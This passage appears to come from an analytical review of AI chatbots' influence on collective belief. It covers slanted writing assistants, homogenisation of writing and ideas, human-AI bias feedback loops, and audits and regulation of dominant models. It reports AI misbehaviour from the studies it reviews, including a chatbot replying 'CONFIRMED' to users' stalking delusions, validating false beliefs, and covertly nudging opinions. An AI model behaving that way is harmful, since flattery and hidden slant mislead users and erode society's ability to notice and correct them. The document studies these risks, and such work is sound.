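The rates of 1 and 21 in 100 come from Kalla's trial, and the rate of 1 in 100 is probably too high for an ordinary chatbot. Kalla's chatbot deliberately argued against each person's existing view, whereas a chatbot that leaned towards Yes couldn't convert people who already agreed. Many ballot measures pass or fail by more than 40,000 votes.

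The lean would matter less if people chose chatbots that leaned in different directions. A conservative who finds ChatGPT too liberal can use Grok, and if enough people do this, the shifts will partly cancel out overall, although the two groups may move further apart. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their party made them less willing to use AI and harder to persuade. Writers also have more control at home than in an experiment where researchers choose the tool, because they can delete a suggestion or turn the assistant off.

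But people can avoid a slant only if they notice it, and most of Jakesch and colleagues' participants did not. People are even less likely to look for a slant in an email program. AI writing suggestions now appear in Gmail, Google Docs and social media, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, and people seldom choose these services for their politics.

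Switching to a competing chatbot also doesn't help if both chatbots share the same lean. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70 per cent of the time, but backed the same trade-off only about 34 per cent of the time when the researchers presented it as new. The chatbots showed no clear bias of this kind in advice about recipes or home heating. This preference for existing policies could favour the left in one country and the right in another, so an audit that looked only for a left or right slant could miss it.

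## Whether people who use the same AI come to think alike

Homogenisation is a fall in variety across a group, and it can affect people's wording, ideas or opinions. Suppose a council plans to close a library, and 100 residents write to it with help from the same chatbot. Their wording is more uniform if the letters share stock phrases. Their ideas are more uniform if nearly all of them mention children's homework, when without help some would have written about the building's history or a warm place to sit in winter. Their opinions are more uniform if people who would have disagreed about the closure now take the same side. A preference that many chatbots share, such as the one for existing policies, could cause any of these changes, but shared phrases are not evidence of shared opinions.

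Researchers measure variety in wording by counting words and phrases. To measure variety in ideas, they often use an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then compare two lists by calculating their cosine similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Someone can also read the texts and label the main idea in each. For opinions, researchers can ask people to rate a statement and see how far apart the ratings are. The average rating alone is not enough, because opinions can move closer together, or be pushed apart by flattery, while the average stays the same.

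### Better stories that resemble each other

AI can improve each person's work while making the group's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, or for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers could use AI. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable they were) than stories by people who wrote alone. Writers who had done badly on a creativity test gained most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

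The researchers then compared each story with the average of the others in its group, on a similarity scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories that people wrote alone. The stories were also about 5 per cent closer to GPT-4's suggestions, which suggests that writers kept to the idea they were given.

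Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which the ideas of people who used ChatGPT were more alike than those of people who used a different creativity tool, although each person's own ideas were about as varied in both groups. A writer therefore has little chance of noticing the similarity. Someone who asks for ten café names gets ten different ones, but she can't see that the owner across the street got much the same list.

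*PersonaMail* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Essays written with the model used a narrower range of words and concepts, and different authors' essays were more alike. Ghosh and colleagues summarise research by Kosmyna and colleagues in which the essays of people who had used AI remained more alike after they went back to writing without it. That would mean they had absorbed something from the AI as well as copying from it.

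However, uniform wording does not always mean uniform ideas. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews studies of models from several companies and concludes that homogenisation affects more than wording. But *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing simpler and more uniform without changing the core content. AI could therefore make a resident's letter about the library sound more like other people's letters without changing her argument.

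People may also be picking up AI's vocabulary in speech. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, cite analyses that found more AI-favoured wording in academics' articles and presentations. The presentations are more informative because speakers can't paste text into their speech, though they may be reading a script that AI drafted. Speakers could also adopt AI's words without adopting its opinions. Thejaswi and colleagues add that some convergence is useful, since shared conventions make writing easier to follow.

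How people use AI probably matters too. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that companies can keep AI's benefits without losing variety if they design the collaboration well. For instance, a writer who drafts her own story before asking for suggestions may be less likely to build it around the AI's idea. Doshi and Hauser's writers could ask for ideas before they began, so the experiment cannot show how much variety would remain if they drafted first.

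### How alike the models' answers are

People who use different chatbots could still converge if the chatbots give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

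Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that such scores need a better comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, so any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike by comparison. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

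Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors for time included a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up on them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

Companies could increase the variety fairly easily. When the researchers asked the models for unusual metaphors, for example by telling them to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent in the best cases. These percentages exclude answers whose main idea was unclear, and such answers became more common. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise, so the instructions mainly made the most common idea less dominant.

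Similar answers are a bigger problem if they all reflect one culture. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, whose title includes the claim that AI suggestions "homogenize writing toward Western styles". Ghosh and colleagues describe a test that compared four models' answers with those Egyptians and Americans gave in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The models leaned towards American and Western answers, even when the researchers asked in the country's main language. An Egyptian who asks such a model about family duties may get advice that fits American values better than Egyptian ones.

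Post-training may be one cause. In research that Ghosh and colleagues cite, models' answers were about half as varied, measured by entropy, after post-training as before it, and the earlier versions were closer to the range of values that people hold. Models can also hide disagreement among experts. When Shi and Haupt had models simulate the positions of 277 professional philosophers, the simulated philosophers agreed on questions that divide the real ones. A student who used such a model to learn what philosophers think could conclude that an open question was nearly settled.

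### Whether opinions converge

The evidence on opinions is less direct. In experiments, slanted writing assistants moved people's opinions towards the slant. This would bring opinions closer together if everyone used the same assistant and the people furthest from its position moved most. But the researchers chose the slant, and chatbots that agree with each user can push opinions apart.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for convergence in ordinary use by analysing a year of conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website. They picked out concepts about morality, politics or religion from the users' own messages and measured how varied the concepts were. On their main measure, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that variety may rise when people learn to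 use a model for more things.

They also checked whether the trend changed when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on what people write about change gradually, so a sudden bend on that date would point to the new version as the cause. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches. When the researchers followed each of the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety pointed downward after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

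These data come from real users, but mentioning a concept is different from holding an opinion. Two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate with a chatbot mention many of the same concepts, while one person who asks about ten religions mentions many different concepts without holding ten views. The fall among GPT-4 users could mean that they discussed fewer subjects, not that they agreed more. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers could measure the spread of users' opinions on a rating scale before and after.

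### How a bias passes from people to AI and back

People now learn from language models, which are trained on people's writing. If companies train later models on what those people write, a small bias could grow with each round. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested a simple version of this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it classified about 65 per cent of the sets as more sad.

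New participants then judged more sets of faces, giving their own answer for each set before seeing the program's. The share of their own answers that were "more sad" rose from 50 per cent before they had used the program to 61 per cent by the end.

When people took the program's place, the bias did not detectably grow. A group that studied the original answers said "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, not clearly different from the 53 per cent in those answers, and people who then saw the group's answers did not become measurably more biased. The researchers also told some participants that the AI's answers came from a person, and others that a person's answers came from an AI.

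| Whose answers people saw | Whose they thought they were | Rise in "more sad" answers (percentage points) | How often people changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's | AI's | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI's | A person's | 3.9 | 17% |
| A person's | AI's | 2.5 | 32% |
| A person's | A person's | 0.9 (not distinguishable from zero) | 11% |

The label mattered most for whether people changed an answer on the spot. Both the label and the answers affected how biased people became over time. An AI could therefore spread a bias further than a person would, partly because its answers are more biased and partly because people defer to it more readily.

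The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Someone who knows only that it rains on 53 per cent of days will be right most often if she predicts rain every day. Glickman and Sharot confirmed that inconsistency was the cause by training the program on two more sets of answers, each with 53 per cent "more sad". When the answers were otherwise correct, the program copied the 3-point bias exactly. When they were otherwise random, it answered "more sad" every time. Post-training might exaggerate raters' slight preference for agreeable answers in a similar way.

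The loop can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with an algorithm that guessed too high made them guess higher. People recognised that the accurate algorithm had influenced them but underestimated the influence of the biased one, which was just as large.

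Judging faces and dots is very different from judging political questions, because people do it in a moment and have no loyalties to defend. A third experiment tested something closer to a social belief. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers, and after seeing some of these pictures, people more often chose a white man as the person most likely to have that job. People who saw abstract patterns instead did not. But the experiment did not compare the generated pictures with pictures chosen by people, so it cannot show whether a newspaper's photographs would have had less effect.

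### Who moves further, the people or the model

Where such a loop ends depends on how fast people and the model adapt to each other. The statistician Morris DeGroot described how a group can reach agreement if its members keep averaging their opinions with one another's. The same approach works for a population and an AI model. Let *P* be people's average view on a scale from 0 to 100, and *M* the view that the model's answers express. In each round, people move a fraction *w* of the way towards the model, and the model, which its developer retrains on people's writing, moves a fraction *v* of the way towards them:

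*new P = P + w × (M − P)*

*new M = M + v × (P − M)*

Suppose people start at 40, the model starts at 60, *w* is 0.05 and *v* is 0.20. In the first round, people move up 1 point to 41 and the model moves down 4 points to 56. This shrinks the gap from 20 points to 15. The gap keeps shrinking by a quarter (*w* + *v*) each round, so their views converge.

That view can be worked out from the starting points. People's move multiplied by *v* is always the same size as the model's move multiplied by *w* (here, 0.20 × 1 = 0.05 × 4), and the moves are in opposite directions. The total *v × P + w × M* therefore never changes. If both sides end at *X*, then

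*(v + w) × X = v × starting P + w × starting M*

Dividing by *v + w* gives

*X = [v ÷ (v + w)] × starting P + [w ÷ (v + w)] × starting M*

The model's starting view has a weight of *w ÷ (v + w)*, which is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20 per cent, so everyone ends at 44. If *v* is only 0.01, the weight is 0.05 ÷ 0.06, or 83 per cent, and everyone ends at about 57. People are no easier to persuade in the second case, but the model hardly moves towards their views. If the developer never retrains it on people's writing, *v* is zero and people eventually adopt the model's view completely, however small *w* is.

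Individuals also become more alike. If everyone moves the same fraction *w* of the way towards the model each round, the distance between any two people shrinks by that fraction. With *w* at 0.05, two people who began 40 points apart are less than 20 points apart after 14 rounds. Retraining the model changes where they end up but not how quickly they converge. Thejaswi and colleagues prove a similar result for writing style.

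### What the averaging leaves out

The calculation assumes that nothing else influences people, but most people are attached to their own views. A farmer who pays for irrigation will keep returning to her opinion about water prices, whatever a chatbot tells her. If each round also pulls people part of the way back to their original views, and the model keeps learning from them, the model's starting view has no lasting effect on their average view. Once the model matches that average, it no longer shifts it, so the average can settle only where it started. Thejaswi and colleagues find the same for style in a version with many writers who each have their own preferences.

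If the model never changes, its influence lasts. When it pulls people as strongly as their old views do, their average view settles halfway between their old average and the model's view. With equal pulls, two people who began 40 points apart end up 20 points apart, whether or not the model changes. Persuasion experiments suggest that old views usually pull harder, since most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. The pull of old views may be weaker on subjects where people have no old view to return to.

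The calculation also leaves out new evidence. One might expect evidence to correct a shared mistake, but Qiu and colleagues prove that it can fail to do so. In their model, each user gathers evidence and tells an AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports back. Each user then treats the report as independent evidence, although her own earlier belief is already part of it. She counts her belief twice and becomes too confident, and the AI learns from her excessive confidence. The group ends up certain of something false if

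*number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1*

Trust here is the weight one side gives the other's belief relative to its own, where 1 is equal weight. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product of the three numbers is exactly 1 and everyone still reaches the truth, but with slightly more trust nobody does. A chatbot with millions of users would reach this threshold at much lower levels of trust, although Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each member of a larger group less weight. The users in their model also never talk to one another, so they cannot find out that they are all repeating the same source.

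The researchers also simulated the process with 100 artificial users, each played by a small version of GPT-4.1, who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about real debates from Reddit. On all four topics, the users ended up close together near one extreme. The simulation illustrates how lock-in could happen, but it is not evidence that people would behave this way, because language models played every part and their instructions specified how far to trust the authority.

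People may also stop looking for evidence. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, notes that language models tend to produce answers near the centre of their training data. In his simulation, people decide whether finding something out for themselves is worthwhile, and those who do so add to public knowledge. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent contributions, so rare knowledge disappears if people stop renewing it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents an economic model of a similar problem, in which AI advice replaces effort that would also have taught the community something. According to *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), which assesses a model of this kind, the collapse depends on how much AI reduces people's effort, which the model does not measure.

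*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes another simulation, by Collins and colleagues, in which people can learn from an AI that follows the population's average. Copying the AI is easy but does not make the population better off, because copiers depend on others to learn anything new. The population does benefit if people work things out for themselves whenever the AI's answer fails. This works only when people find out that an answer was wrong, and in politics they often don't.

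Real societies have several rival models. If groups use models that start from different views, each group may become more uniform while the groups stay apart. Rival models preserve less variety if they give similar answers, as Jiang and colleagues found, or if their developers train them on the same text. A model that adapts to each user can preserve many distinct writing styles, according to calculations by Thejaswi and colleagues. For beliefs, however, Qiu and colleagues warn that personalised models may only replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user.

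## Whether strong AI influence is a loss of collective control

When people's views settle close to a chatbot's, the chatbot has influenced them strongly, but they may still control what they believe. Nearly everyone who thinks that smoking causes lung cancer learned this from doctors, teachers or health officials. Yet if the doctors had been wrong, other researchers could have checked the evidence and published a correction. The tobacco companies cast doubt on the link while hiding what they knew, which made their influence much harder to contest, whether or not it was stronger.

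A society has collective epistemic control when it can notice, contest and correct how its shared beliefs form. The size of an influence on those beliefs is not enough to show whether the society still has that control.

### What it takes to be in control

Writers on AI often use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer restrain an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this leaves out what people wanted control for. They define control as the ability to set goals one could plausibly achieve and then achieve them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if AI-made fake evidence swamped the courts, judges could no longer reliably find out what happened, even though no AI would have replaced them.

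Nobody formally sets goals for a society's beliefs. But Chin and colleagues allow for goals that people reveal only by what they do, and a society that pays for schools, statistics offices and public inquiries evidently wants to find things out. Suppose it wants to know whether a vaccine is safe. According to their account, it needs four things:

- It must be able to decide that the question matters, and to change its priorities later.
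- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Somebody collects reports of side effects, somebody judges them, and somebody withdraws the vaccine if necessary.
- It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, such as a flood of invented reports.
- The organisations involved need compatible goals, which they lack if the manufacturer gains by hiding bad results.

It also matters who has the control. A government that used AI to steer public opinion might gain control while its citizens lost it.

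Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over people from the power to do things. Someone has power over another person if he can get her to do what she otherwise wouldn't, but this need not disempower her. A good basketball coach decides how his players train and where they play, but with their consent and for their benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power over others "domination". He mostly leaves open what makes such power illegitimate, but one plausible factor is that the holder could use it against people's interests or ignore those interests.

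Power to do things is different because one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. When a researcher cures cancer, she gains wealth and her patients regain their health, so all of them can do more.

A chatbot can affect both kinds of power. If it explains a patient's test results in words she understands, it shapes her beliefs and makes her better able to look after herself. But if the company behind it could skew the explanation to sell her a drug without her being able to find out, the company would also have illegitimate power over her. Bales notes that shaping what people want and believe is a way to exercise power, so AI could steer civilisation indirectly while people still made the decisions.

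### Four tests

Together, these accounts suggest four questions to ask about any strong influence on a society's beliefs.

- Can people see it? Someone outside the company has to be able to find out which way an AI moves beliefs, and roughly how far. Individual users needn't notice it themselves, just as most people never test their own drinking water.
- Can they contest it? Critics have to be able to reach the public, and the people who run the system have to answer them.
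- Can they correct it? Somebody needs the authority and the means to change the system, and has to act before the influence has done most of its work.
- Can they turn to independent sources? Such sources have to exist, people have to know how to use them, and they must not share the AI's mistakes.

Counting sources is a poor way to judge their independence. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 per cent of questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1 per cent of questions. If both are wrong on the same 8 per cent, the second chatbot fails in eight out of ten cases where the first one does, so a second opinion adds little. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity has been resilient largely because its many parts fail in different ways.

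A society can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree. The influence's size also matters, since a society cannot lose much control to an influence that hardly changes anyone's beliefs, however secret it is.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that ordinary users were losing control of their judgment. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

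A chatbot could disempower someone who is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. It might convince her that the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about nature, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks. Losing a skill or deferring to someone does not count as disempowerment on its own, so a person who uses GPS and can't navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

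Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a tool that keeps individual conversations private. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

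| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

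The signs in the last column included users telling Claude it had opened their eyes to a conspiracy and then acting on that belief. Other users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

In some of the worst conversations, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. But Claude rarely invented things outright. More often, it validated what the user already believed, or gave precise answers about things it could not know, such as what somebody else was thinking. Users mostly invited this by asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and they seldom pushed back against the answer.

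The rate of moderate or severe potential was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent according to the paper, though the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5 per cent. It was roughly 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, the most common use.

Moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic keeps most conversations only briefly, so the researchers measured this trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. People discussed risky topics more often, which explains part of the rise, but the rate also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. New models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide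 in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that relies on complaints will therefore miss users who have come to believe in a conspiracy, even if it hears from those who regret a message they sent.

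Training on people's preferences may not remove the problem either. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and picked the best using an Anthropic preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way did not much change how often they were disempowering.

### How far to trust the rates

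All these figures depend on an AI's judgment of something subjective. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones.

Because severe cases are so rare, small rating errors can also greatly distort their estimated rate. If Opus wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe for beliefs, about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300 would be false alarms. The rate could also be too low, because the first filter dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who later regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

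The rates also don't measure how many people are at risk. If someone has ten conversations a week, and each has an independent 1 in 1,300 chance of severe potential to distort her beliefs, her chance of having at least one such conversation in a year is about 33 per cent. The true share of users who have one is probably far lower, because the risk was higher among people who were in distress or depended heavily on Claude. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not measure this share.

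The study covers only one company's chatbot. It does not compare Claude with the friends or relatives users might have asked instead, the same gap Tappin found in the research on flattery. The study is good evidence that such conversations happen in large numbers, but it cannot show whether AI has made people's judgment worse than it would otherwise have been.

### From one person's beliefs to a society's

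If a chatbot convinces a man that his neighbours are spying on him, it may ruin his life without affecting what his country believes. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level does not always mean losing it at a higher one. For example, the Titanic would probably have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Several further things would have to happen for individual distortions to add up to a collective loss of control.

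The distortions would amount to a loss of collective control only if they concerned matters that people decide together. Many of the distortions in Sharma and colleagues' study were about partners and relatives, but in some conversations Claude passed judgment on public figures or endorsed false claims about vaccines, topics that are closer to politics.

Strong AI influence would be a loss of collective control only if AI systems also pushed people in a common direction or left them with too few shared facts to settle anything. A chatbot that flatters its users doesn't push them all toward the same view, but it could still make a public inquiry useless by convincing each side that the inquiry had proved it right.

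Next, the distorted beliefs would have to affect decisions. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not measure, one way this could happen. People who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it, even if the AI subtly changes the values their work expresses. A ministry that drafted policy with AI could gradually depart from what its staff or voters wanted, even if each document looked fine.

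Finally, the usual ways of correcting false beliefs would have to fail. Families, doctors, newspapers and courts correct many false beliefs before they spread. They can still do this when a thousand people have unrelated delusions, but they might not if doctors, journalists and judges all share the same slight error.

A society could also lose control without much harm to individuals. For example, voters might all get accurate answers about a proposed dam from the same chatbot and vote according to their own values, but have no other way to check the answers. None of them would be situationally disempowered, but they would be safe only as long as the company kept its chatbot accurate, and they would not know if it stopped. Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, so a low rate of situational disempowerment in their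 study would not rule it out.

### One dominant model with a hidden slant

Suppose a country is about to vote on selling its public water company, and four in five voters ask the same chatbot about it. The chatbot's answers favour the sale 52% of the time and oppose it 48% of the time, and everything in them is true.

No voter could detect a two-point lean by asking the chatbot three times. An auditor could detect it, but would need about 4,900 answers for an 80 per cent chance of telling 52 per cent from 50 per cent. A university could afford to collect that many, but the audit would work only if the company allowed it, the auditor thought to test this topic, and the chatbot gave auditors the same answers as voters. If any of these conditions is not met, the country fails the first test.

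If the auditor does publish the result, critics can contest the slant, though many people will ask the chatbot whether the audit is any good. Correcting the slant is harder, because only the company can change the model and it has no competitor pressing it to do so. The law may not help much either. Chin and colleagues cite a recent German ruling on Google's AI Overviews that makes a company liable for damage from new statements its AI generates. But an answer that favors one side only through the order of its true points contains no false statement to sue over.

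Independent sources would still exist, such as the water company's accounts and the speeches of people who oppose the sale. Voters' ability to use them would depend partly on practice. In one experiment that Chin and colleagues describe, people who had been using AI solved 57 per cent of fraction problems after it was unexpectedly taken away, while people who had never had it solved 73 per cent. Solving fractions differs from judging a political question, but reading a set of accounts is also a skill that people can lose.

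This country would have a serious control problem even if the slant changed very few votes, as Kalla's trial suggests it would. The greater danger is that the company could increase the slant before the next vote, and the country would be no more likely to notice.

### Several rival models under open audit

Now suppose four companies share the market in a second country. Independent auditors put thousands of questions to the same apps that voters use and publish the results every week. One of the chatbots persuades voters far more effectively than the hidden slant did in the first country, and campaigns use it openly.

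People in this country may change their minds more often, but they have much more control over how this happens, because they can see the influence and companies have a commercial reason to publicise their rivals' faults. The audits need to be frequent, because ChatGPT's answers about the 2026 midterms changed within about a week of the vote.

Competition between chatbots does only a limited amount to correct their faults. It works if users leave a chatbot when an audit finds it slanted or inaccurate. But some users might leave an accurate chatbot for a more agreeable one, and competition would then favor the less accurate one.

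The four chatbots may also be less independent than they look. If they were trained on much the same text, they may share a bias towards existing policies, and auditors who only compared them with one another would miss it. Auditors therefore also need to compare them with outside sources, such as official records or the range of views among experts. Businesses face a similar problem. Chin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault at one of them could affect many firms at once.

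### Whether company control is already a loss

Some people would say that both countries have lost control, because private companies decide what the chatbots say. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Bales cites, holds that domination requires only the ability to interfere with people, whether or not anyone uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. By this standard, it makes no difference that a company has so far been fair. The company could change its model's answers for millions of people tomorrow, as xAI did several times with Grok, and those people cannot vote its managers out. If Sahoo is right that cultural loss makes itself hard to notice, they may not want to vote them out.

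Those who think competition and regulation keep control in human hands can reply that newspaper owners have long had this kind of power. Readers tolerated it because they could buy another paper, and because courts and rival journalists could expose a lie. Similarly, xAI changed Grok after users and reporters drew attention to its answers. Chatbots also explain almost anything people ask about, which newspaper owners never did. Chin and colleagues stress that control is not always a fixed quantity, so a company can gain some without the public losing any.

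I think the argument from domination needs more than the ability to mislead, since every publisher and doctor has that ability. It should depend on how easily people could find out they were being misled and what they could do about it. Company control is already a partial loss of collective control where outsiders cannot test the product people use, or where the alternatives have the same faults. The loss is much smaller where audits are open and the alternatives differ. Users noticed the changes to Grok, but this is only mildly reassuring because the changes were crude.

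Kulveit and colleagues warn that regulation also carries a risk, because it could give the state great power over how citizens understand the world. Chin and colleagues add that a government can weaken voters' threat to remove it by restricting what people may say. Laws that give auditors access to the models avoid most of this danger, because they make the influence visible without dictating the models' answers. Sahoo argues that rules should also protect cultural variety, since a standard based only on the dominant group's values would remove the differences that help a society recover from its mistakes.

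The right speed for regulation depends on its purpose. Chin and colleagues suggest that slowness can be an advantage when humanity is setting its goals, because it leaves time to find out whether a new goal does any good. That advantage doesn't apply when a chatbot is giving millions of people the wrong polling date.

### What could be tracked

Sahoo's index measures how far AI has replaced people. Finding out whether people have lost control would also require tracking how well a society can notice and fix problems.

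| Test | What to measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The share of widely used chatbots that outsiders can test as users get them; the days between a change in a model's slant and the first public report of it | Companies block auditors, or users find a change long before auditors do |
| Contesting | The share of published findings to which the company responds with a change or a reason | Companies ignore most findings |
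| Correcting | The days between a published finding and a fix; the number of people who get the faulty answer in the meantime | Both numbers rise |
| Independent sources | How often leading models make the same mistake; how well people check claims without AI; the share who rely mainly on AI | Shared mistakes and reliance rise while people's own accuracy falls |

Other companies could also repeat Sharma and colleagues' study, since the researchers published their instructions for rating conversations. A yearly figure from every large provider would show whether Claude is typical and whether the rise has continued. It would be even more useful if the researchers followed the same consenting users over time and used the same instructions to rate conversations between friends.

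Sahoo proposes that if one of his scores fell by more than a set amount within 12 months, regulators would have to open a review and the companies would have to justify themselves. But people learn to satisfy a measure without doing what it is meant to measure. Chin and colleagues give the example of Wells Fargo, a bank whose incentives for selling extra accounts led staff to open fake ones. An AI company could similarly improve its average repair time by reporting hundreds of trivial faults and fixing them within the hour. The auditors would therefore have to choose which faults to count, and keep their test questions secret until they had the answers.
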